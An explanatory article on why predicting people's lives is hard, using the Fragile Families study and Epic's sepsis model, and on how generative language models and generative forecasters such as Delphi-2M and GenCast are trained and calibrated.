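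Sara McLanahan, one of the researchers behind the family study, told Princeton University (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and found some support for both explanations. They chose many families whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted.

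One boy, called Charles, was predicted to have a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother ended the arrangement. A girl called Bella began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly. No survey at age 9 could have recorded either event. In other cases, a better survey might have helped. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, and the survey had no questions about neighbours.

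Each extra question can reduce irreducible error, but it also leaves fewer similar people to learn from, which can increase learning error. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, the possible combinations of answers would far outnumber the people who have ever lived.

Six outcomes might also have been an unlucky choice. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds …*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from honours classes to how often the teenager ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single input was 0.01. For 31 per cent of outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average for everyone.

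A few outcomes were far more predictable. The R² was 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the teenager's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes tend to persist. For height, a model using only the child's sex reached 0.33, and one that also used the child's height percentile at age 9 matched the winning model, which was chosen from thousands of candidates.

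The 2026 results come from half of the sample, since Cantrell and colleagues are saving the other half for a final check. They used standard methods. Some newer methods, including models pre-trained on many different tables of data, might do better, and government registers covering millions of people might also give different results. But the low scores are hard to attribute to one weak team or one badly chosen outcome.

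### The Epic sepsis model

It is hard to predict a teenager's grades six years ahead. Predicting which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within hours or days seems easier. More than half of American hospitals and health systems used software from Epic Systems, which sold a model to predict sepsis. The model's first version was a form of logistic regression, so it worked like the loan formula with more inputs. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

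In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, using nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the main results. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model raised alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients developed sepsis. It missed two-thirds of all the patients who developed sepsis, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

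Epic disputed the study, and Singh didn't think the company had miscalculated its figures. The two sides had defined the outcome differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that definition by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, which is similar to the bank's mistake of including letters from debt collectors.

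Results from other outside tests varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a later paper, reports that published AUCs for the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is good.

Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all tool and released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. They ran the old version silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients:

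| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 1, four systems, 2023–25 | Version 2, four systems, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second row in the newer tests is based on an alert level low enough to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. The new version is clearly better, but at least 74 per cent of the patients it flags still turn out not to have sepsis.

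This is largely because sepsis is rare. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed it. The model caught 60 per cent of them, or about 25. It also wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the other 959, or about 163 people. So only 25 of the 188 patients flagged, about 13 per cent, had sepsis. A hospital may accept that if checking a patient takes a nurse two minutes, but not if every alert leads to a course of antibiotics.

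The scores also meant different things at different hospitals. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, a cut-off of 14 caught 60 per cent of cases at Michigan, while the cut-off that caught the same share at Emory Healthcare in Georgia was 37. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many patients or receive far too many alerts. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital test the model locally.

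The new version often flagged patients before clinicians had ordered tests or treatment, with a median lead of 1.4 to 7.1 hours at the four systems. The study wasn't designed to test whether this saved lives. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the first.

### The case against predicting people

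Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard such failures as typical. In their book, *AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they complain that the term "AI" covers both chatbots and the software that banks use to assess borrowers, although the two have little in common. They write that predictive AI, meaning systems that predict social outcomes such as crime or job performance, "often does not work at all", but they are cautiously optimistic about generative AI in the long run.

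One of their examples is an 85-year-old American woman whose insurer used an algorithm to estimate how long she would need care. It predicted that she would be ready to leave after 17 days. On the seventeenth day she was in severe pain and couldn't push a walking frame without help, but her insurance payments stopped anyway. The harm came from two separate mistakes, a poor prediction and a decision to trust it over her actual condition.

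*Against Predictive Optimization*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas, makes the argument more systematically. They use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 real applications and selected eight with especially serious consequences. These eight included tools for bail, hiring, lending and child-protection investigations.

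The team compared the eight with seven criticisms from earlier research. Three have already come up, namely poor stand-ins for the real goal, training data that don't match the place of use, and the limited predictability of people's lives. The others are:

- A correct prediction can still lead to a bad decision.
- A model may work worse for some groups or reinforce existing inequality.
- People need a way to contest decisions, and providing one uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save.
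- People change their behaviour to suit the model. A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant, and so would have given people a reason not to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would rank higher.

In *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan report that every criticism applied to all eight. They conclude that developers should have to show that a new system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it.

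The finding that all seven criticisms applied to all eight systems is less decisive than it sounds, because the team chose high-stakes systems and criticisms that challenged developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Some of the evidence is also partial or circumstantial, often because developers release so little. The study shows that these problems are common in important systems, but it doesn't measure how often predictive tools do more harm than good. Still, the demand for evidence from developers is reasonable, since they hold the data that outsiders would need, and the Epic model spread to hundreds of hospitals before independent researchers published its real accuracy.

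Narayanan and Kapoor also think many of the flaws are permanent. They imagine three defendants who get the same risk score because they have the same age, criminal record and family history. One is deeply remorseful, the police arrested another by mistake, and the third intends to complete the crime. The score can't reflect these differences, so some of its error is irreducible. A judge who talks to all three might tell them apart, but might also mistake good acting for remorse.

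### Predictions that change the outcome

The philosopher Carissa Véliz of the University of Oxford has a more basic objection, which would apply even to an accurate model. She argues in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* that a prediction can't be a fact, because there are facts only about what has already happened, and that many predictions are "power plays in disguise". Her 2026 book *Prophecy* compares algorithmic forecasts with those of ancient oracles and court astrologers.

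She tells a story about King Louis XI of France, who planned to have his astrologer thrown out of a window. Louis first asked the man how long he would live. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, and Louis spared him. The forecast did not have to be accurate to save him, because the king only had to fear that it might be true.

Véliz told Warburton, in *The best books on Prophecy*, that predictions are "closer to veiled commands" than to descriptions. Someone who announces that there will soon be no jobs for computer scientists is in effect telling students to choose another subject. Unlike a weather forecast, which can't affect the rain, this prediction can help make itself true. If enough students avoid computer science, companies may struggle to hire programmers and therefore automate more of the work.

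In most of her examples, a prediction comes true because someone believes it. Oedipus believes the oracle and flees from the people he thinks are his parents, which leads him to fulfil the prophecy. A predictive model's output can help make itself come true even if the person never hears about it, because the institution acts on the number. If the bank charges our applicant a higher interest rate because of the 27 per cent, the monthly payments go up and default becomes more likely. If the applicant then defaults, the bank records another case of a missed payment followed by a default, and the next version of the model may give missed payments even more weight. Wang and colleagues cite evidence of a similar effect in the courts, where setting higher bail for defendants who seem likely to reoffend can make them more likely to do so.

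Predictions can also change the outcomes used to judge them. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and they prevent sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. Alerts can instead make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had taken cultures and given antibiotics, and an alert might prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened, but they think the effect was probably small, since sepsis rates didn't change when the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

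Véliz argues that prediction also encourages surveillance, because companies that want to forecast people's lives need to watch them. She says that when predictions about people become more accurate, it is because somebody is determining what those people will do. Her example is a prisoner, whose location tomorrow is easy to predict.

That is true of prisoners but too strong as a general rule. Cantrell and colleagues could predict teenagers' heights and their parents' marriages fairly well, though nobody controlled either. Unpredictability is not always a sign of freedom either. Bella's grades were hard to predict because her father died. Véliz's argument is much more convincing where the organisation making the forecast also controls the outcome, as a court does when it sets bail or a lender does when it sets an interest rate.

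### How people compare

None of these criticisms shows that people would predict better without a model. Without one, judges and loan officers would still have to make predictions to decide who gets bail or a loan.

Psychologists have compared statistical predictions with professional judgment for decades. Paul Meehl reviewed the early evidence in a 1954 book and found that simple statistical rules generally did at least as well as trained professionals. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a later review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which covered 56 years of such studies and found a modest overall advantage for the statistical methods. One reason is that a formula gives two identical files the same score, while a tired person may not.

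Bail is a good test of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor write that tools for predicting crime are only slightly more accurate than random guessing. But Lundberg and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that replacing judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model could cut the number of people in pretrial detention by 40 per cent with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. Both claims could be right, because a model that is only slightly better than chance could still predict better than judges do. However, the 40 per cent figure does not come from a trial, and nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

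In the Fragile Families Challenge, a four-input formula predicted nearly as well as complicated algorithms. This undermines the case for buying an expensive and opaque model when a simple formula does nearly as well, and Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers check for this before they adopt one. The results don't favour human judgement either, because the Challenge didn't ask teachers or social workers for predictions.

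Some kinds of prediction work very well. Weather forecasters have physical laws, constant new measurements and a result to check every day. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Peter Bauer and colleagues reported that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day of useful range per decade. Lundberg and colleagues expect people's lives to be more predictable over very short periods, or when an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value.

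Credit meets the second condition reasonably well, because people who have repaid debts tend to go on repaying them. Lenders also have records of millions of past loans, with a fairly clear outcome for each. Above all, a lender can make good use of a probability without knowing which borrowers will default. If a bank makes 10,000 loans, each with a well-calibrated 27 per cent risk of default, it can expect about 2,700 defaults and set its interest rate to cover them. But each applicant has only one loan, and the 7,300 or so who will repay are charged the same higher rate as those who won't.

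## How does a generative model differ from a predictive one?

A loan applicant with one missed payment and 25 months in the same job could type those facts into a chatbot and ask how likely they are to default. The chatbot might reply with a percentage, as a bank's predictive model would. But the bank fitted its model to the outcomes of past loans, while the chatbot's developer trained a language model mostly on text. A language model is also a statistical predictor, trained to predict the next token rather than the event the user is asking about.

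### How a language model writes

Software first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which often has 100,000 entries or more. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. With only two tokens, this would be the same calculation as the bank's conversion from log-odds.

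Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate the step with a vocabulary of just four words. The text so far is "So long and thanks for":

| Next word | Score | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

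Separate software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the software picks a special token that marks the end.

The software could always pick the most likely token, but the resulting text tends to be dull and repetitive. It could also draw a token at random, weighted by probability. That mostly gives sensible words, but a real vocabulary has so many unlikely tokens that the software will pick one of them fairly often. A lecture in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* gives "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel" as an example of what can result.

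Developers therefore adjust the draw. One method is to divide every score by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, as the last two columns of the table show. Another method, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them to make up, say, 90 per cent of the probability.

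Because of random sampling, a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question, whereas the bank's formula always gives the same applicant the same score. Users don't normally see the probabilities, and a sentence may read just as confidently whether the model gave its key word a probability of 0.44 or 0.95.

### What the model learns from text

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in an existing text. It uses cross-entropy loss, the same negative-logarithm loss as the bank's model, but with a longer list of possible outcomes. If the next token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and if it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53.

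The bank had to wait years to find out whether each borrower would repay, whereas the text used to train a language model already contains the right answer at every position. One cleaned-up collection of web pages has 156 billion tokens, and nearly every one can serve as a labelled case.

A model can learn about more than words by learning to guess them, because many words are hard to guess without some knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that mentions roses, dahlias and peonies and ends with "I was surrounded by". A model that has learned that these are all flowers will predict the next word better, as will a model that has learned the answer to "The square root of 4 is". Another of their examples is "The professor said that", after which a model may learn to expect "he". That prediction can match what people have written and still be a poor guide to whether a professor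 is a man.

The model then answers a question by continuing a text. If the text is "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" followed by "A:", the likely next tokens are "Charles" and then "Darwin". This works well when writers have usually stated the correct answer.

The loan question is harder. A model that had only been pretrained could compute the probability that a description of the applicant continues with "defaulted". But that would be an estimate about texts, and people write more about loans that go wrong than about loans that are repaid. The model could therefore be right about the next word and far too pessimistic about the applicant. It might also draw on published default rates and estimate the applicant's risk quite well. The pretraining loss can't distinguish between these cases because it measures only how well the model predicts text, not whether borrowers repay.

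### Post-training

A model that has only been pretrained, known as a base model, is awkward to use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompted one, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the protection of new plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through post-training, answered the prompt in two sentences and stopped.

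Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token. The loss is the same as before, but the training text now shows the behaviour the developers want.

In the next stage of training, people compare two responses to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given response. The reward model is a predictive model in the classical sense, since it estimates one defined quantity. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

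Unlike instruction tuning, this stage scores each response as a whole and can also teach the model what to avoid. Lambert says it mainly changes style, including warmth, tone and format. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, so too much training on it can make the model worse. A known side effect is a bias towards long answers. If raters prefer a confident answer to a correct but hesitant one, the training will also favour confident answers.

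Some tasks allow a more objective reward. A computer can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether a program passes its tests, without asking people which response they like. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and a typical round goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer the developers know.
2. A program compares the final answer in each attempt with the correct one.
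3. The training algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this approach for its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the results to hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, rather than to large-scale human annotation. The first version, R1-Zero, skipped instruction tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), its rewards came only from fixed rules, such as matching the answer, running the code and using the required format. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how it learned to spend longer on problems and revisit its first approach, even though nobody showed it worked examples of how to reason. For the full R1, DeepSeek later added a round of training that combined these rules with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

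A model that reasons at length still writes one token at a time. It writes out its working before its answer, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next one. This helps with a long sum for the same reason that paper helps a person, because the earlier steps are written down and can be used again.

DeepSeek's R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator when it was released in early 2025, but many current systems can. The model writes a request in a set format, and the surrounding software runs the search or calculation and pastes the result into the text, which the model then continues. For the loan question, such a system could look up this year's default rates instead of relying on its training text. The answer would then also depend on which pages the search returns and whether the model uses them properly.

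### Two meanings of "generative"

Statisticians called models generative long before chatbots existed. They write x for the inputs, such as the facts in a loan application, and y for the label, such as default. A discriminative model, such as a bank's logistic regression, estimates p(y|x), the probability of the label given the inputs. It can estimate the risk of default for someone who missed a payment, but not how common missed payments are.

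A generative model in this older sense estimates p(x, y), the probability of each combination of inputs and label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 old loans ended in default, and 60 of the defaulters and 180 of the other 900 borrowers had missed a payment. The probability of a missed payment with default is 0.06, and the probability of a missed payment without default is 0.18. The chance of default after a missed payment is then 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.18), or 25 per cent. The bank can also use these figures to make up realistic loans. It would label 10 per cent of them as defaults, then give a missed payment to 60 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest.

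Even if a small bank only wants the 25 per cent, a generative model may be the better choice when it has few old loans. Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* tests the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". It compares logistic regression with naive Bayes, a simple generative model that treats the inputs as unrelated to one another among borrowers with the same outcome. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well, but naive Bayes can get close to its own best performance with far fewer cases.

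*Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics* uses "generative AI" in its everyday sense of AI that makes something, such as words, images or sounds. A spam filter that uses naive Bayes is generative in the statistical sense, but hardly anyone would call it generative AI. A base language model fits both senses. It estimates the probability of one token at a time, and multiplying those estimates gives the probability of a whole text. For example, the chance that "So long and thanks for" continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 34 per cent.

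"Predictive AI" usually refers to what people use a system for, while "generative AI" refers to what it produces, so one system can be both. The difference is much clearer between two typical examples, the bank's model and a chatbot:

| | Bank's loan model | Chatbot's language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | Whether a borrower defaulted within two years | The next token in existing text, then responses that people prefer or a program accepts |
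| Output | One probability | Text of any length, which may include a probability |
| Range of questions | One | Almost any question that people can put into words |
| How an error shows itself | Over many loans, the defaults don't match the probabilities | A statement is false, but only someone who checks it will notice |
| What a test score covers | Default among borrowers like those in the test | The kinds of question in the test, with no guarantee for others |

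### Generative models that forecast

Some systems don't fit neatly into either category. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) adapts GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to medical histories. The resulting model, Delphi-2M, is unrelated to the Ask Delphi website. Its tokens stand for diagnoses instead of pieces of words. Its vocabulary covers 1,256 diagnoses, death, and details such as sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol consumption.

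Delphi-2M treats a person's medical history as a list of ages and diagnoses. It is a version of GPT-2 modified to account for the time between diagnoses, which matters in a way that the gap between words doesn't. It uses the person's exact age at each event to predict the next event and how long it will take to occur. At any age, it gives a daily rate for every disease. Software can draw a next event from those rates, add it to the history and repeat the process to simulate the rest of the person's medical life.

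Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and checked it on another 100,639. They measured the AUC among people of the same sex and similar age, so that the score wouldn't be higher just because older people are more often ill. The AUC averaged about 0.76 and fell to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. It averaged 0.69 in a stricter test on later records from the same study, and 0.67 when the model was tested, without retraining, on 1.9 million people in Denmark.

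These scores are moderate, but they cover more than a thousand diseases at once. Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores doctors already use. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar.

Its simulated lives are useful for groups but not very reliable for one person. Shmatko and colleagues cut off 63,662 real histories at age 60 and had the model continue them. In the first simulated year, about 17 per cent of the diagnoses were correct, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for guesses based on age and sex alone. Yet across the whole group, the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 were close to the real ones.

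Delphi-2M also learned patterns that came from gaps in the records. Hospital data were missing for some participants, and hospitals diagnose most cases of septicaemia, a severe blood infection. The model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate for people who had any other hospital records as for people who had none. Some of that difference is probably real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but some of it is due only to the missing data.

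Epic, the company behind the sepsis model, has built a much larger system of this kind, called Comet. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Epic's researchers and their partners, describes how Comet was trained on the records of 118 million patients. To estimate the risk of an event, Comet simulates many possible futures for the patient and counts how many include it. If 5 of 25 simulated years include a hospital admission, the estimated risk is 20 per cent.

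Comet is a direct test of Vapnik's advice. Waxler and colleagues compared it on 78 tasks with models they had trained separately for each task, including logistic regression. Comet generally matched or beat the best of them without being trained for any particular task. It lost in some areas, such as patients treated for high cholesterol, where the specialised models were better at predicting every diagnosis. The team couldn't explain why. Even for these patients, Comet reached an AUC of 0.93 for predicting chronic heart failure within a year.

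The sepsis model is a reason not to treat a developer's own figures as conclusive. Epic has since changed Comet's name to Curiosity, and Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that 20 healthcare organisations are testing it before a release planned for March 2027. In a study of 3,000 emergency patients with abdominal pain, Yale researchers found that Curiosity predicted later hospital admissions better than a conventional model. Two of Comet's original authors also work at Yale, so results from hospitals that had no part in its development would be more convincing.

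HealthFormer goes further and predicts the effects of treatment. Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues describe the system in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026). They trained it on 667 kinds of measurement, from blood tests to sleep, taken from more than 15,000 people. To simulate a drug, they add a token for the drug to a person's history and compare the predictions with and without that token. They checked the system's predictions against 41 effects measured in published randomised trials. HealthFormer got the direction of the effect right every time, and in 30 cases its average prediction fell within the trial's margin of error.

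HealthFormer also improved predictions for 27 of 30 diseases and causes of death, compared with using only age, sex and body mass index. To make these predictions, the team fed the generative model's internal summary of each person into a standard survival model, a specialised predictive model that estimates the risk of an event over time.

Weather forecasting may be the strongest case. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, produces a global forecast for the next 15 days. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) explains that the model takes the two most recent states of the weather and generates a possible next one, 12 hours later, by gradually refining random noise. It then feeds that state back in to generate the next, until it has generated 30. Running the model again gives a different possible forecast. If it rains in London next Friday in 30 of 50 runs, the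 forecast is a 60 per cent chance of rain.

In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) compared their forecasting system of the same name with the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast was more accurate on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 targets, such as temperature at a given height a given number of days ahead. It generates a forecast in eight minutes.

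A generative model can forecast well. Delphi-2M and GenCast differ from a chatbot mainly in their data. For Delphi-2M, the next token is a diagnosis that a real person received, and for GenCast, the next step is the weather that followed, so predicting the next item is the same task as predicting the event. A chatbot predicts words, and words about an event can be wrong, out of date or fictional.

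Even with the right data, a realistic simulation may be wrong. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) points to the risk of simulated histories that look plausible but are medically invalid. Developers can measure that error by comparing the simulations with later records. They can also combine the two kinds of system. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that a medical chatbot could call on a model like Delphi-2M when it needs an accurate number.

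### "It only predicts the next word"

Critics often object that chatbots only predict the next word. The best-known version of this argument comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings together pieces of language according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* quotes one of the paper's authors, who later explained that parroting doesn't mean repeating text word for word. The model has learned which pieces of text tend to go together and produces probable combinations of them.

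Pretraining gives this argument support because its loss rewards a likely falsehood over an unlikely truth. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper, who rejects the parrot label, describes asking the base version of GPT-2 who was president in 1880. The model continued the sentence with an invented politician, whom it falsely described, in the style of a history book, as "the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year".

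But *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* also points out that the label "stochastic parrot" covers several arguments, and that people keep using it after others have answered one of them. A chatbot does produce text by repeatedly choosing a token, but that doesn't mean the model contains only facts about which words go together, or that it can only recombine what people have already written. The mathematics results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the second claim, because nobody had written those proofs before.

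Some of the best evidence about what models contain comes from the board game Othello. Jaax Labs describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model only on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They still found a representation inside the model of which pieces were on which squares. When they edited this representation, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. Tracking the board helped the model predict the next move, so training on moves taught it to do so.

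Anthropic found something similar in poetry. A model that writes a rhyming couplet one word at a time can get stuck if it reaches the end of a line without a suitable rhyme. Machine Pareidolia's *The Cathedral and the Stones* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku identified possible rhyming words before it started the line, then wrote the line to end with one of them. Boris the Brave's *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* (2026) explains that the researchers could detect a concept such as "rhymes with rabbit" inside the model and change what the model wrote by altering that concept.

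These experiments refute the claim that predicting the next word can never involve more than surface patterns, but they don't show that a chatbot has an accurate model of everything it writes about. Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and every game in the training data obeyed them. The economy doesn't follow such exact rules, and a lot of what people write about it is wrong.

Piper objects mainly that the phrase describes only the first stage of training. She argues that after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, a chatbot is better described as a machine for finding the response its creators would most approve of. One reader replied that a language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, because later training only shifts the probabilities and nearly all the information is already in the base model.

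The reader is right about the mechanism, and Piper probably goes too far when she credits post-training with almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour. But saying that post-training "only shifts the probabilities" understates the change. In a base model, a probability of 0.44 for "all" is an estimate of how often writers continue that way. After reinforcement learning, it is just how often the system will write "all", because doing so has tended to lead to rewarded answers. A chess program can also assign a probability to every legal move, but we wouldn't call its choice a prediction of what most players would do.

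In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that too much emphasis on next-token prediction confuses levels of description. He says people are predictors in the same sense as AI, since they predict what they will see and hear next. Not every neuroscientist accepts the theory of the brain behind this comparison. His more general point holds without that theory, since we can know how a system was trained or how it produces output without knowing what it computes in between.

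Reinforcement learning can bring the training target closer to what the user wants, but only where somebody can supply a suitable reward. For a proof, a computer can determine the reward by checking every step. To reward accurate answers to the loan applicant's question, a developer would need records of which borrowers defaulted, the same records the bank used to build its model.

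## What does it mean when a chatbot says "70 per cent"?

Unlike the bank's 27 per cent, a chatbot's "70 per cent" is text that the model generates in the same way as any other word. It may also differ from two other numbers that people could reasonably call the model's probability.

### Three numbers for one question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a town council will approve a new bridge before 1 July. A researcher with full access to the model could measure its answer in three ways. The results here are invented:

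| Quantity | How the researcher gets it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Asks for only "yes" or "no" and reads the probability of "yes" as the next token | 80% |
| Share of repeated answers | Asks 100 times, lets the model reason before each answer, and counts the times it ends with "yes" | 55% |
| Stated percentage | Asks the model to write down the chance of approval | "70 per cent" |

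The first two would roughly agree if the model answered immediately and the software drew tokens at a temperature of 1, because "yes" would come up in about 80 of 100 runs. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of "yes" rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, so it comes up in about 94. Reasoning before answering also changes the share, because some runs might discuss the council's budget problems and end with "no".

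The stated percentage is only loosely connected to either number. "70" is itself a token, and the model might give it a probability of 0.4, with most of the rest going to "65" and "75", so another run could produce a different percentage.

Even the token probability depends on how the researcher measures it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five open models and measured the probability each model assigned to its own answer after different prompts. For the same answers, the average was 0.15 when the prompt contained only the question and 0.73 when it was the original prompt, which had also asked for a confidence figure.

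Most users see only the stated percentage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated ones, or the reverse. Good results for one are therefore not evidence about the other.

### How many cases a check needs

Researchers can check all three quantities against outcomes if they measure them the same way each time and record them in advance. The council's decision alone would settle very little. A rejection would be unsurprising if the chance of approval were 55 per cent, and would happen one time in five even if it were 80 per cent. Asking the model 100 times doesn't help, because there is still only one decision to compare the answers with.

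The researcher needs many different questions. Even if a model's "70 per cent" is perfectly calibrated, the number of events that happen will usually be anywhere from four to nine out of 10, or from 61 to 79 out of 100. It takes about 320 events to measure the true frequency to within 5 percentage points, and the researcher needs a separate set for forecasts of 90 per cent. The questions also have to be reasonably independent, because a hundred questions that all depend on the same election provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones.

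A very large error takes fewer forecasts to detect. If only 10 of 100 events happen after forecasts of 70 per cent, those 100 forecasts are enough to show that something is wrong.

### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tested the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities before and after post-training. Using multiple-choice questions, it compared the probability the model gave each letter, A to D, with how often that letter was right. The pretrained model was "highly calibrated", but the post-trained version was clearly worse.

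There is good reason to expect pretraining to produce calibrated models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, imagine a model that is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. Lowering its probabilities for those answers would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so training should remove such an error if the correction is easy to learn.

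Reinforcement learning creates a different incentive. Suppose "A" is right 70 per cent of the time on some type of question, and the model is rewarded for each right answer. It gets the most reward by always choosing "A", so the probability it gives "A" moves towards 100 per cent, although "A" is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the second quantity, the share of repeated answers, on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was correct. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step, and post-trained models were not reliably calibrated either. The researchers argue that a model can be calibrated in this sense only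 if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will give. That is difficult when the answer depends on a long calculation.

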